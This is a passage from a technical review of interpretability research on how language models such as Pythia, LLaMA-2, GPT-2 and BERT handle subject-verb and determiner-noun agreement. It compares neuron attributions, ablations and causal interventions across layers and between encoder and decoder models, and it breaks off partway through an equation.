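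The same calculation gives a limit below 0.1 for each of the other seven neurons. An attractor by itself hardly activates any of them, so the model has largely identified which noun the verb should agree with before layer 14. An attractor might still weaken a neuron that the subject has activated. The published averages do not rule this out, because they combine sentences whose two nouns match with sentences whose nouns differ.

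The circuit also works on new verbs, which suggests that the readout neurons favour singular or plural forms of verbs in general. But that test also swapped the transport head's output, so it does not isolate what the eight neurons contribute.

### Neurons that push against agreement

Five of the eight neurons make agreement worse. Neuron 2511, for example, is active after a plural subject and lowers the logits of plural verbs. When Yao and colleagues set any one of the five to its average activation, the logit difference rose by 2.7% to 7.0%. When they set all five to their averages, it rose by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34. This is within the range expected from adding the five separate effects, so the neurons seem to work largely independently.

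Four of the five opposing neurons in the circuit are in layer 15, the last layer, while all three neurons that support agreement are in layer 14. This partly reflects selection, because Yao and colleagues deliberately kept strong opposing neurons. Still, a neuron with a high score in the last layer does not necessarily help the model to agree, and a count that ignores the sign of the scores adds the opposing neurons to the late peak.

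Opposing components occur in other models too. In Gemma 2B, one attention head in the last layer works against the correct verb in both English and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, 12 of the 82 high-scoring neurons that Arora and colleagues list at the last token have negative scores. The negative scores sum to about −0.8 and the positive scores to about 6.9, so most of this model's late peak consists of neurons that support agreement.

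Yao and colleagues do not propose a purpose for the opposing neurons, but they may keep the model from becoming overconfident. If only two verb forms compete, a logit difference of 3.48 gives the wrong form a probability of 3.0%, and a difference of 4.34 gives it 1.3%. In real text, the supposedly wrong form sometimes appears because the writer made an agreement error or the sentence continued in an unexpected way. If this happens in more than about 2% of cases, the smaller logit difference gives a lower average training loss. If so, removing the five neurons should make the model's probabilities less accurate on ordinary text, even though the logit difference grows.

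The neurons might also compensate for overshooting in layer 14. If so, ablating neuron 1160 should reduce the activation of neurons such as 2511 in layer 15, and the measured effect of the ablation would understate what neuron 1160 normally contributes.

Or the five neurons might have a different function. A neuron that is active after plural nouns could lower "are" to make words such as "who" or "and" more likely, since these can also follow "The guards near the doctor". The logit difference would show only the harm to agreement, because it compares only verb forms. Listing all the words that the five neurons raise and lower would be a simple check, but Yao and colleagues report only the neurons' effect on verb forms.

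### Neuron 5279 in LLaMA-2

Neuron 5279 in layer 30 of LLaMA-2 7B is on more of Niu and colleagues' lists than any other neuron in that model. They do not interpret it, so any account of its role is an inference from their tables. The table below compares three possible accounts with the lists. The neuron may favour singular words, words without a final -s whatever their number, or default forms (the singular of a noun, the bare form of a verb and the masculine of a reflexive).

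| Words | On the list? | Singular | No final -s | Default form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular singular nouns ("store") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular singular nouns ("mouse", "octopus") | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Plural verbs ("have") | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singular verbs ("has") | No | Yes | No | No |
| Singular reflexives ("himself", "herself") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Masculine reflexives ("himself") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
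| Feminine reflexives ("herself") | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plural reflexives ("themselves") | No | No | No | No |

The grammatical number account fits worst, because it fails for both kinds of verb, irregular nouns and "herself". The spelling account fails clearly only for "herself", and the default account only for irregular nouns.

A neuron's absence from a list is weak evidence, though, because each list holds only the strongest neurons. The list for feminine reflexives contains five other neurons, so neuron 5279 may raise "herself" but score too low to be listed. Being listed is stronger evidence, but there may be fewer independent listings than the tables suggest. The two lists for regular singular nouns, with and without an adjective, contain the same seven neurons and have identical reported measures of how concentrated the scores are, so both may come from a single search.

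Other neurons on the lists support the spelling account. None of the plural-verb neurons in LLaMA-2 is also listed for plural nouns or plural reflexives, though one would expect that overlap if late neurons tracked number in general. But three of them, including neuron 5279, are also listed for singular, masculine or feminine reflexives, none of which end in -s. Neuron 3619 in layer 30 is listed for both regular plural nouns and irregular singular nouns, and neuron 8169 in layer 31 for both plural reflexives and irregular singular nouns. Number can't explain these pairings, but spelling might, because some irregular singular nouns, such as "octopus" and "oasis", end in -s.

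The plural verbs in the test sentences are a problem for a simple spelling rule. They include "haven't", "don't" and "weren't", but singular forms such as "hasn't", "doesn't" and "isn't" do not end in -s either. The neuron might respond to something broader than a final letter, such as the bare form of a verb, but "weren't" is not a bare form.

GPT-2 has some late neurons that follow word form and others that follow number. Neuron 17 in layer 11, the last layer, is listed for plural verbs and masculine reflexives, like neuron 5279. Neuron 379 in layer 10 is listed for singular verbs and singular nouns, which fits number and contradicts the spelling account.

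Multiplying neuron 5279's output weights by the unembedding matrix would directly test whether its effect depends on spelling or on grammatical endings. If the neuron lowers the logits of words that end in -s throughout the vocabulary, including adverbs such as "always", spelling is the best explanation. If it lowers the logits of only third-person verbs and plural nouns, its effect depends on grammatical endings. Niu and colleagues did not report which words the neuron lowers. They concluded more generally that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words appear, and that these do not match grammatical categories.

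### Neurons and the contexts that activate them

Another way to interpret a neuron is to look at the text that activates it most. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B. The highest-scoring neuron for agreement, number 11158 in layer 30, has its strongest positive activations on the pronoun "it". An automatic description of another high-scoring neuron, in layer 31, mentions "they" and similar pronouns.

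When the subject is "it" or "they", the last token itself gives the subject's number. In "The secretaries near the cars", the number has to come from an earlier noun, "secretaries". Both neurons have high scores on sentences like the second, in which only the subject changes and the attractor stays the same. They therefore seem to respond to the subject's number whether it comes from a pronoun at the same token or a noun several words back, as one would expect if they read a number the model has already computed.

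The second-highest neuron, number 10537 in layer 29, is harder to interpret. It is most active before forms of "to be" in several languages, but its strongest negative activations come before both the Italian plural "siano" and the English singular "'m". These examples give little reason to expect it to separate "has" from "have", though a neuron may behave differently on ordinary sentences than on the passages that activate it most. Its output weights would show directly how it affects the two verbs.

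### General accounts of late layers

Niu and colleagues summarise an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues (2021) that the input weights of an MLP act as keys, each of which responds to a pattern in the text, and that the output weights act as values, which shift the probabilities of the next word. The readout neurons in Gemma and Pythia fit this description well, except that they respond to a signal from an attention head, and the pattern of words that produced the signal may be several tokens away.

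*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that neurons that raise the probability of a set of words become more common after the middle of the network, and that neurons that lower it outnumber them in the final layers. Pythia-1b shows the same order on a very small scale: the neurons that support agreement are in layer 14, and most of those that oppose it are in layer 15. Lad and colleagues likewise describe a last stage in which models suppress irrelevant features and finalise their predictions. If the opposing neurons belong to that stage, they may have little to do with agreement itself, and similar neurons should appear for choices that involve no grammar.

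An experiment on factual recall by Arora and colleagues provides a comparison. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced the neurons behind its answer, "Austin". Neurons associated with Texas were in layers 6 and 21, and neurons that promoted naming any capital were in layers 17 to 23. The neurons that promoted the word "Austin" were in layers 30 and 31, and one of them is described as "words ending in 'un'". When the researchers changed the activations of the capital neurons or the "Austin" neurons, the model's answer changed accordingly.

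In this example, the model determines the kind of word several layers before the particular word. Gemma 2B shows a similar order for verbs, with a neuron for common singular and plural forms in layer 13 and one for particular languages in layer 17. This order could help explain why LLaMA-2's agreement neurons are in layers 30 and 31. Niu and colleagues scored neurons by the probability of one exact word, which favours neurons that determine the word's final form over those that determine only its number. Neuron 5279 would then score highly for nouns, verbs and reflexives because it affects a feature of word form that all three share.

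If so, the layer where conversion begins depends on where the grammatical number arrives, and the layer where it ends depends on how specific the word choice has to be.

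## Encoder models compared with decoder models

Most of the agreement neurons described so far are in decoders, but the neurons for verb agreement are also concentrated in the late layers of BERT, an encoder. Of the seven neurons that Niu and colleagues list for BERT's choice of verb form, six are in the last two of its 12 layers, about the same share as in GPT-2. This suggests that verb neurons are not in late layers because decoders process text only from left to right. The two kinds of model differ more in the neurons for determiners and nouns, and in how many neurons are involved.

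### A blank position with words on both sides

In BERT, a mask token replaces the verb, and attention heads at that position can collect information from both sides in every layer. In "The guard near the doctors ___ proud of himself", the word "himself" after the mask also shows that the subject is singular. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-word prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is masked too.

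A decoder's vector at "guard" does not depend on whether a second noun follows, while BERT's can reflect the rest of the sentence from the first layer. An encoder could therefore mark a noun as the subject at the noun itself, but a decoder has to select the subject at a later position in the sentence.

The mask token has the same embedding in every sentence, so it starts without grammatical number. As *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) points out, BERT's output always comes from this token, whereas GPT-2's comes from whichever word is last. An attractor just before the verb therefore cannot affect BERT's prediction unless an attention head copies the attractor's number to the mask position.

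Unlike a decoder, BERT has to move the subject's number to another position even when the subject is right beside the verb. If token position matters, BERT should lack the first-layer neurons that GPT-2 has for phrases such as "this mouse", and its attributions should look similar whether the subject is adjacent to the verb or separated from it. BERT does lack those neurons, but the evidence on whether its attributions look similar is mixed.

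### The layer after the last layer

BERT also has a small trained layer that GPT-2 lacks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compare the final steps of the two models. Let x be the last layer's vector at the prediction position, LN the normalisation step and W the output matrix. GPT-2 computes:

probabilities = softmax(LN(x) W)

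BERT first transforms x:

x′ = GELU(x W_FC + b_FC)

probabilities = softmax(LN(x′) W + b)

In the 12-layer BERT, W_FC has 768 × 768 weights, an eighth as many as one MLP block. BERT therefore has 768 nonlinear units between its last numbered layer and the vocabulary. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues searched these units for neurons. Some output-side processing could happen there without appearing in any count of neurons by layer.

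The extra layer also makes the formula for direct contributions inexact in BERT. A last-layer neuron's output passes through GELU together with everything else in the stream, so its effect on "is" and "are" depends on the other neurons' outputs. Integrated gradients accounts for this because it measures the change in the final probability.

It is unknown whether the extra layer helps to choose verb forms. Kobayashi and colleagues examined only the biases, which shift BERT's predictions towards frequent words. They measured the divergence between BERT's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text. Removing the extra layer's bias raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22, while removing the normalisation step's bias raised it to 0.39. Any effect on agreement would come from the weights, which they did not analyse. BERT's last two numbered layers still hold most of its verb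 neurons, so the extra layer does not handle agreement alone.

### BERT's agreement neurons

The clearest result for BERT comes from a task that a decoder cannot do: choosing a determiner to match a noun on its right, as in "Carl cures ___ horses". Niu and colleagues put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into 1,000 sentences and searched for the neurons responsible for predicting "this", "that", "these" and "those".

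They found one neuron for each grammatical number. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (the layers run from 0 to 11) was selected for every pair with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was selected for no plural pairs, but for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that" according to the main text, or 88% and 81% according to the appendix. The paper lists the same two neurons for all four BLiMP sets with a masked determiner, including those with irregular nouns or an adjective between the determiner and the noun.

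Neither neuron is in the last layer, partly because Niu and colleagues excluded a strong candidate there. Neuron 1835 in layer 11, the last layer, was selected for 92% of the pairs with "this" and 90% of those with "that", more often than neuron 2096. They excluded it because it was also selected, with very high scores, for 3% of the pairs with "these". That is a reasonable rule for finding a neuron that tracks number.

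The neurons they kept also come before a more specific neuron. Neurons 1094 and 2096 each support both words of their grammatical number, while one of the strongest neurons in layer 11 supports "that" but not "this". Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B likewise determine the kind of word before the particular word.

When BERT has to supply the noun instead, as in "Tracy praises those lucky ___", the lists grow to dozens of neurons, probably because the answers are now many different nouns rather than four determiners. Decoders can also do this version of the task, so we can use it to compare them with BERT. The table gives the share of listed neurons in roughly the top sixth of each model, which is the top two layers of BERT and of GPT-2 and the top five of LLaMA-2.

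| Word the model predicts | BERT, layers 10–11 | GPT-2, layers 10–11 | LLaMA-2 7B, layers 27–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 6 of 7 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 10 |
| Singular noun after an adjective | 16 of 22 | 8 of 13 | 7 of 7 |
| Reflexive | 2 of 5 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 14 |

BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are nearly the same for verbs. For nouns, BERT falls between the two decoders. Only the reflexives look different, and BERT has just five reflexive neurons, one in each layer from 7 to 11. BERT therefore differs from the decoders in degree, and about as much as they differ from each other. *Jump to Conclusions* found similar trends in BERT and GPT-2 using linear maps to read predictions from each layer.

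BERT has no listed agreement neurons below layer 7, while GPT-2 has 26 for determiner-noun agreement in its first layer. The blank mask can explain this difference for the first layer, because a neuron there can respond to the grammatical number of "this" only if attention has already copied it to the mask. It does not explain why layers 1 to 6 all lack such neurons, since BERT's heads could copy the number from a neighbouring word at any depth.

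BERT's scores were also more consistent from prompt to prompt. Its determiner-noun sets had R² scores between 0.55 and 0.67, while none scored above 0.48 in either decoder. This may be partly because the task is better defined for an encoder. When a full stop follows the mask, exactly one word is missing and it must be a noun. For a decoder, the word after "those" could also be an adjective, so neurons that promote nouns over adjectives can score highly too.

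BERT's lists allow another comparison that the decoders do not. In two BLiMP sets, the subject is masked and the verb shows whether it is singular or plural, as in "The ___ cleans every public park". For these sets, Niu and colleagues list neuron 1350 in layer 11 for singular subjects, and neurons 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11 for plural ones. All three are also on lists for nouns that follow a determiner, but none is on the lists for verbs. The neurons therefore seem to depend on the kind of word BERT has to predict, and little on whether its number comes from a determiner on the left or a verb on the right. This is the pattern expected from output-side processing, but the lists contain only the strongest neurons, so weaker ones might respond to number in general.

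The verb lists offer slight evidence for the opposite view. GPT-2 has the same verb neurons with and without attractors, but BERT has a plural neuron (2253 in layer 9) listed only for the two sets with attractors. This neuron could help resolve a conflict between nouns. But the sets also use different verbs, such as "haven't" in one and "suffer" in another, so the neuron may favour certain verb forms instead.

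### From the subject to the mask

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced the subject's grammatical number through BERT by reversing its encoding at different layers and positions. Their sentences had a relative clause between the subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", and BERT chose between "is" and "are".

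They first trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects, using the vectors at the subject. The classifier's weights give one direction that carries number. They removed that direction from the vectors, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated the process until they had eight perpendicular directions. To reverse the number in a vector h, they computed:

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈)

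Each b is one of the directions, and λ is the component of h along it. Setting α to 1 erases the number, and setting it to 2 reverses it. The main results use α = 5, which turns each λ into −4λ, so the false signal is four times as strong as the true one was.

The effect depended on the layer. Hao and Linzen count the embeddings as layer 0 and the output of the last layer as layer 12.

- In layers 0 to 6, reversing the number at the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero, provided that no other word showed the subject's number. Reversing it at every position did no more.
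- In layer 8, reversing it at every position lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Reversing it at the subject alone lowered it only to 57.5%.
- In layer 12, reversing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy to 7.6%, once they had retrained the classifiers on vectors from that position.

The number therefore starts at the subject and ends at the mask, but its path depends on the sentence. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. Reversing the number at the subject had no effect in such sentences, and neither did reversing it at both the subject and "admires". Hao and Linzen concluded that an extra cue makes BERT spread the number over several positions.

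Another possible explanation for the second of these null results is that the classifiers, which were trained on nouns, missed how BERT represents number on verbs. In the embeddings, only "author" and "admires" can carry the author's number, so reversing it in both words should have worked there.

The results were similar in 25 other BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. When applied to words other than nouns and verbs, the intervention left BERT's predictions of those words as good as before, so it did not simply damage the model. The same change along eight random directions raised the perplexity of those words, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold.

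Without an extra cue, the subject's grammatical number stayed at the subject's position in BERT until about layer 9 of 12, three-quarters of the way up and close to the depth of the main transport heads in Pythia and Gemma. BERT could have copied the number to the mask in its first layers, so reading from left to right cannot be why number arrives late in decoders. The timing also fits the neuron lists, because all seven verb neurons are in the three layers above this one, which is layer 9 in Hao and Linzen's numbering and layer 8 in Niu and colleagues'.

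The timing is less certain for two reasons. With α = 5, a strong false signal at the subject could outweigh a weaker true signal that had already reached other positions, so information about grammatical number may start to spread earlier than the results suggest. In layers 10 and 11, the first set of classifiers may also have failed because the directions for number had changed, not because the subject no longer mattered. Layer 12 is the only layer where the subject certainly no longer matters, because BERT's output depends only on the vector at the mask.

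Studies that use classifiers without interventions mostly find that syntax can be read from layers below the top. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 56 such studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, and the middle layers were the most common answer. The review also notes that these studies usually found syntax in other layers too, and that they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

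### One curve in XLNet, two in BERT

XLNet helps separate the direction in which a model processes text from the position at which it predicts each word, two properties that usually go together. When Finlayson and colleagues tested it, it processed text from left to right, like a decoder, but predicted each word at that word's own position, like an encoder. Unlike GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, XLNet had a similar curve for all six sentence structures.

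Finlayson and colleagues concluded that XLNet has a single mechanism for agreement, and suggested that this is because of how it was trained. XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, which might prevent it from developing a special mechanism for neighbouring words. A simpler explanation is that XLNet never predicts the verb at the subject's token. Finlayson and colleagues tested neither explanation.

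They also compared the top 5% of neurons for each pair of structures and found less overlap in XLNet than in the other two models. This result fits poorly with a single mechanism. Two structures can therefore have the same curve by layer while depending on different neurons.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* found two curves for BERT and every other model it tested, one for subjects next to the verb and another for subjects separated from it. If the position of the prediction were all that mattered, BERT should also have one curve. The study applied the measure of Finlayson and colleagues to BERT, similar models for French, German, Dutch and Finnish, multilingual BERT, and XGLM, a multilingual decoder. It used up to 200 sentences for each structure, and the encoders also received a word after the verb, as in "The doctor near the cars ___ it".

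This supports the view that adjacent and separated subjects involve partly different mechanisms, since the two curves in BERT cannot result from the subject and the prediction sharing a token. But the study used only three structures: an adjacent subject, a prepositional phrase and a relative clause. The last two both put a second noun between the subject and the verb, so the second pattern may be caused by the competing noun rather than by distance. In GPT-2, a single adverb changed the curve. Running BERT on sentences such as "The kids gently ___ it" would show whether an adverb also changes the curve in an encoder.

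The curves also varied by language among the single-language encoders, even though most of the languages are closely related. Within each multilingual model, the curves for different languages were very similar. Training one model on several languages seems to put agreement in the same layers for all of them, although not necessarily in the same neurons.

### How many neurons, and in how many languages

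The same researchers measured how concentrated agreement is among neurons. They ranked neurons by natural indirect effect and replaced their values with those from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number. They started with the top-ranked neurons and added about 100 at a time. The combined effect rises as they add neurons that favour the right verb and falls as they add neurons that oppose it. The table shows the results for English sentences with the subject next to the verb. The neurons are again entries of each layer's vector, not MLP neurons.

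| Model | Type | Layers | Neurons needed to match a full swap | Neurons at the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 12 | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | Encoder | 12 | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Decoder | 24 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | Decoder | 24 | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The fourth column is a poor basis for comparison. A full swap often had an effect a hundred times smaller in the encoders, so fewer neurons could match it, and 1.0% was the smallest group the researchers tried. They rely on the last column instead and conclude that agreement neurons are sparser in encoders. In the other languages, the encoders reached their strongest effect with 2.9% to 10.6% of neurons, except multilingual BERT in French, which needed 29.8%. XGLM needed 18.0% to 37.5%. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, almost every group of neurons added to XGLM's effect,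 so agreement across a distance involves most of the model.

In multilingual BERT, a full swap often had almost no effect, while the best group of neurons for adjacent subjects had an effect of about 340. If the effect were the same for every sentence, that would be a change of 5.8 in the logit difference. The researchers infer that many neurons respond strongly to agreement, but that a larger number of neurons with weak opposing effects cancel them out. If so, tests of the model's output underestimate what it represents.

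The inference needs a control, because adding neurons in order from most helpful to most harmful tends to produce a rise and then a fall even if their individual effects are mostly noise. The best group also combines activations from two different sentences, a state the model would not reach on real text. Choosing the neurons on half of the sentences and measuring their effect on the other half would show how much of the 340 is real.

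To measure overlap between languages, the researchers compared the 30 strongest neurons across all layers. Two random sets of 30 in multilingual BERT would share at least one neuron about 9% of the time. In XGLM, the overlap was above chance for all structures. It was no larger for the same structure than for different ones, which suggests that a few neurons are involved in agreement regardless of structure. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was above chance only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences with subjects separated from their verbs. Even in XGLM, most of the neurons were specific to one language.

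The neurons in both models seemed specific to agreement, because they hardly overlapped with those for common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", or for plausible combinations, such as "red apple".

The researchers suggest that decoders represent sentence structure differently because they read from left to right. But XGLM also has five times as many parameters as multilingual BERT and twice as many layers. If a full swap barely changes multilingual BERT's choice of verb, many of its 30 strongest neurons may have unreliable scores, which would lower the overlap between languages regardless of architecture.

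### Architecture or something else

Comparing BERT with GPT-2 Small controls for more variables than most encoder-decoder comparisons. Both models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries, with 110 million and 124 million parameters respectively. They differ in training text, objective and accuracy. On the agreement sentences in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), BERT got 96.9% right, GPT-2 Small 91.9% and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 95.6%. LLaMA-2 7B has over 60 times as many parameters as BERT, so a difference between those two models is weak evidence of a difference between encoders and decoders.

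Large differences in size also affect newer comparisons. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear classifiers to look for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, in five encoders and five decoders. The spread of this information across layers depended more on the individual model than on whether it was an encoder or a decoder. However, the encoders had at most 570 million parameters, while the decoders had at least 14 billion. The properties also did not include grammatical number.

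Two 2026 studies compare models of similar size by using masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words and can see both sides of each gap. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two decoders that other researchers had retrained in this way: LLaMA-2 7B, which became DiffuLLaMA, and Qwen2.5 7B, which became Dream. Using integrated gradients, they found the 1,000 most important connections for each task and computed their average depth, with each layer l weighted by its total attribution A:

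average depth = Σ l × A_l / Σ A_l

| Task | Qwen2.5 → Dream | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a year later than the one mentioned | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In the first two tasks, the words on the left are enough to determine the answer, and the average depth of the important connections moved by at most 5.6 layers, not always in the same direction. In the other two, the answer has to fit the whole sequence, and the important connections moved close to the bottom layers. Kong and colleagues did not test agreement, but a verb that follows its subject resembles the first two tasks, so letting a decoder see the words on both sides should move its agreement neurons only moderately. Choosing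 a determiner for a noun on its right is more like the last two tasks, so comparing BERT on determiners with a decoder on verbs would mix the effects of architecture and task.

Retrained decoders may not behave like models trained from the start to use context on both sides of a token. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the vectors in Qwen2.5, in Dream, which was retrained from it, and in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream still closely resembled Qwen2.5. LLaDA's vectors changed little up to layer 13 and most in layers 24 to 31, and the model kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems when the researchers skipped six layers. Large changes near the output are evidently not unique to decoders.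 But the study measured overall change, and agreement depends on very few directions, so a layer that barely turns a vector could still move information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) introduces the Ettin suite, which has the best-matched models for this comparison. The suite contains pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same training data, number of layers and width. The models in each pair differ only in whether a token can attend to later tokens and whether the model learns to fill in masked words or predict the next one. Weller and colleagues compared the pairs on classification, retrieval and text generation, but did not look for agreement neurons.

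The Ettin models could also be used to separate the effect of reading direction from the effect of where the prediction is made. Weller and colleagues trained some of the decoders further as encoders, and had them predict each masked word at the position of the token before it. When the subject comes directly before the verb, these models predict the verb at the subject's token, as GPT-2 does, but they read the words on both sides. If this shared position allows agreement neurons to appear in early layers, the retrained models should have such neurons for adjacent subjects and verbs, and the original encoders should not.

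## Interventions that separate working out the number from writing the verb

Output-side processing and late computation both predict high attribution scores in the last layers, so more scores cannot distinguish them. Intervening on the model's internals can, if the two explanations predict different effects on the verb. Few published interventions were designed to compare these explanations, and some rule out less than they seem to.

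### Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons

Niu and colleagues set each of BERT's two number neurons to zero and measured how the probabilities of words that can stand before a noun changed. Without the plural neuron, in layer 9, BERT gave a lower probability to all the plural words they tried, including "two", "both" and "several", and a higher probability to most of the singular ones, such as "one" and "every". Words that go with either number changed little. They had found the neurons using only "this", "that", "these" and "those", so the plural neuron's effect extends well beyond the words used to find it. Removing the singular neuron, in layer 10, had a weaker effect, mostly in the opposite direction.

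The adjective "scattered" also became less likely without the plural neuron, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. But "scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, so a model that has correctly recognised a plural noun should assign the word a higher probability. Removing the plural signal would therefore make "scattered" less likely under either account.

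Although the probabilities shifted, BERT rarely changed its choice between the right and the wrong determiner:

| Example | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "those horses" | 100% | 94.8% | −5.2 |
| "those oases" | 99.5% | 96.9% | −2.6 |
| "these gray books" | 97.1% | 94.4% | −2.7 |
| "that purple octopus" | 97.4% | 95.4% | −2.0 |

Suppressing a neuron changes which verb form the model chooses only if the neuron contributed more than the full logit difference between the right and wrong forms. Suppose that difference is 4 and the neuron supplies 1 of it. If only these two forms compete, suppressing the neuron raises the probability of the wrong form from 1.8% to 4.7%, but the model still chooses the right one.

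Niu and colleagues report that suppressing GPT-2's singular neurons lowered the probability of singular verbs and hardly affected plural ones. Suppressing its plural neurons had a larger effect. The effects were weaker in LLaMA-2. The neurons may contribute little individually, other neurons may have the same function, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

Compensation by later layers cannot explain the whole result. LLaMA-2's only listed neuron for singular verbs is in the last layer, so no later layer could make up for its loss. But in BERT, two layers follow the plural neuron and could make up for some of its loss.

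The top-scoring neuron in a large model can also have little effect, because its rank depends on how its effect compares with those of other neurons, not on the effect's absolute size. Suppressing a single neuron only repeats the measurement that its integrated-gradients score approximates.

Suppressing the neurons in progressively larger groups could distinguish small separate contributions from redundancy. The preference should weaken steadily if each neuron adds a little, but change little until the last one is suppressed if they are backups for one another. Arora and colleagues needed circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes small contributions plausible but does not rule out some redundancy.

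If the late-computation explanation is right, suppressing neurons should do the most harm where the number is hardest to work out. In BERT, suppression did the most harm on the simplest phrases, and adding an adjective between the determiner and the noun did not increase the harm. This is only slight evidence against late computation, because an adjective has no number of its own and so does not compete with the noun. A direct test would suppress the verb neurons and compare error rates on verbs with and without attractors.

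The same editing method also gives weak control over facts. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data. The results for grammar and facts would be similar if the method selected influential output neurons for any kind of word, or if its scores had a general bias.

### Damage to early layers

A different kind of damage hurts agreement most in the layers where attribution scores are low. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose inputs to the nonlinear function, over ordinary text, had a distribution furthest from a bell curve. They measured this by Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Such neurons tend to respond very differently to similar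 inputs. One in Pythia 1.4B, for example, separates "for" from "the".

In each selected neuron, they replaced negative inputs with zero and left positive ones alone:

a′ = max(a, 0)

This change moves the neuron's gate by at most 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, because the nonlinear function there is SiLU, which never falls below about −0.28. Even this small change made the model much worse at grammar. The table gives accuracy on BLiMP and on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexives and words such as "ever". Chance is 50% on both.

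| Neurons changed in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | TSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% with the most unusual distributions | 77.5% | 55.2% |
| 1% at random | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| 40% with the least unusual distributions | 81.5% | 85.9% |

The last row is a control that reduced the model's general ability to predict text by about as much as in the second row. The control raised errors on science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the unusual neurons. The damage from the unusual neurons is therefore at least partly specific to grammar.

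Kong, Ning and colleagues then divided the 32 layers into eight groups of four and damaged one group at a time. Damaging the early groups had much larger effects than damaging later ones, and especially increased BLiMP errors on ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. Yet Arora and colleagues found the highest agreement scores in the late layers of the same model.

A small example shows how a layer can be essential and still score low. Suppose that the model's preference for "are" over "is" is a product:

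logit difference = g × s

Here s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and g is 4 whenever the model has recognised the structure of the sentence. If early neurons set g, they have the same activation on "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinets", so their paired score is zero. But if damaging these neurons reduces g to zero, the model no longer prefers either verb form.

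A zero baseline would give these neurons some credit, but only at tokens the researcher scores, and the credit might be split among so many neurons that none ranks highly. Relevance patching freezes the attention weights, so it would also miss these neurons if they work by helping a later head find the subject.

The neurons that Kong, Ning and colleagues damaged may work in this way. Compared with the control, the damage made determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation harder to predict, but not nouns or main verbs. The most affected words mark how a sentence fits together, and a model needs information about that structure to distinguish a subject from an attractor.

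The pattern across layers could also have other causes. An error in the first layers passes through the rest of the network and can grow, so early damage might look worst for almost any task. Because the controls changed all layers at once, they do not show whether the early peak is specific to grammar. The researchers also point out that the intervention itself, setting negative values to zero, does the most harm to neurons that distinguish two inputs by giving them different negative values, which is more common in early layers.

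Damaging early layers disrupts agreement, so the last layers do not handle it on their own. This effect does not favour output-side processing over late computation, because both need earlier layers to recognise nouns and sentence structure. It does show that ranking neurons by attribution score is a poor guide to which layers a model can do without.

### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

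A more direct test is to change the number signal before the late layers receive it and see whether the verb follows. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* does this in Gemma 2B, at the transport head in layer 13. At the last token, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of one direction v from the head's output a:

a′ = a ± αv

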